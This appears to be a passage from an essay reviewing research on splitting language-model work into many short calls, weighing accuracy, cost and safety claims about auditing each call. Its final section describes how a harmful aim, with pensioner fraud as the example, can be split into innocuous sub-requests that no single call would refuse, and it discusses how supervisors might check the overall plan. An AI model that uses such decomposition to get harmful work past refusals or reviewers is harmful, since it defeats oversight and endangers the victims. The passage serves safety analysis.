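The first version of the study, from March 2026, attributed the recovered part to the format and at least some of the rest to a real loss of safe behaviour. The revised version drops this division because restoring the options also changed the prompts in other ways, so it isn't known how much less safe the models really became.

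In a related test, three calls each received the full question and a fourth combined their answers. The multiple-choice score was 772 out of 1,100, the same as with one direct call. Using several calls probably starts to lower scores when a call lacks something it needs to answer well, which is a risk in any system that keeps its calls narrow. But nobody would need to split questions this short, and the tests did not cover scheming or agents with tools.

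### When is splitting worth it?

The best argument against splitting a task is that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) starts from this principle and finds that single agents match or beat groups of agents on questions with several linked steps, when both have the same limit on how much reasoning they can write. But the principle favours the single agent only if it makes full use of its context, and models make more mistakes as their context fills up.

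Anchan and Sen turn this into a rule of thumb. Suppose the risk of error at each step rises by λ for every token in the context, each step adds *a* tokens, a note to the next agent takes *n* tokens, and each handoff adds a risk *h* of losing something important. One agent per step then beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

2(*h* + λ*n*) / (λ*a*)

Their example is an agent that works through a ledger. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a note takes 300, a handoff carries a 2% risk, and the risk of error rises by half a percentage point per 1,000 tokens. Splitting the task is then worthwhile from the 22nd transaction on. If a better model halves that rate, splitting is worthwhile only from the 42nd, and if a full context does no harm, it is never worthwhile. Longer usable context windows therefore weaken the practical case for short calls, even if they don't affect the safety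 case.

They also ran such a ledger with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. From separate measurements, they predicted that splitting the work among agents, with five transactions each, would do better from about 10 transactions. The split system did do better with 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they didn't test shorter ledgers. In another test, the same model did sums after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It made hardly any more arithmetical errors, but the share of answers missing the required final line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Short calls may therefore help a model follow instructions even when they don't improve its reasoning.

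How well the work is divided matters more than the number of calls. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which GPT-5 had to process investors' transactions buried in long price tables. When an expert decided how to divide the work, the score rose from 57 to 96.5 for about 16% more money. Systems that divided the work automatically gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much.

Short calls are therefore a good choice for work that people already know how to divide, such as screening studies, classifying records or checking thousands of invoices against the same rules. They also suit research on several independent questions. A single long call will usually do better on work that is harder to divide, such as METR's long repair tasks.

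End-to-end training makes long calls even better at such work, because developers can reward a model for the result of a whole run. They can also train a system that splits the task into short calls this way. Zhang and colleagues made a small model better at calling itself by using reinforcement learning on its final answers. On a larger scale, this training would keep the calls short but favour whatever improves the final result, including sub-questions and answers that no longer mean much to a person reading them one at a time.

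### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Meyerson and colleagues expect tiny steps to make AI safer because each call gets little information, auditors can check it easily, and small models can do most of the work. They also think collusion between calls would be harder. In their experiment, a small model did all the work on one puzzle. They didn't test the other claims, though it is plausible that calls as small as theirs get little information and are easy to check. Disagreement in the votes also gives a supervisor an easy hint about which steps to check.

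Checking each call on its own doesn't reveal the purpose the calls serve together. Suppose someone wants to defraud pensioners. One call writes a polite letter about a change of bank details, another sorts a list of customers by age, and a third writes a program that sends personalised emails. Any of these could be an ordinary office request, so a model or reviewer that sees only one call has no reason to refuse it, although a model given the whole assignment could.

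Someone therefore has to check the plan as well as the individual pieces. In the Hanoi experiment, the plan was a fixed program and one strategy, so a supervisor could read it once and know the plan for all million moves. A recursive language model writes a new plan for every input, but the plan is code and may be short enough to read along with a sample of the sub-calls. When a parent agent assigns work to helper agents, a supervisor can read every assignment and still not know what the helpers did for the next hour.
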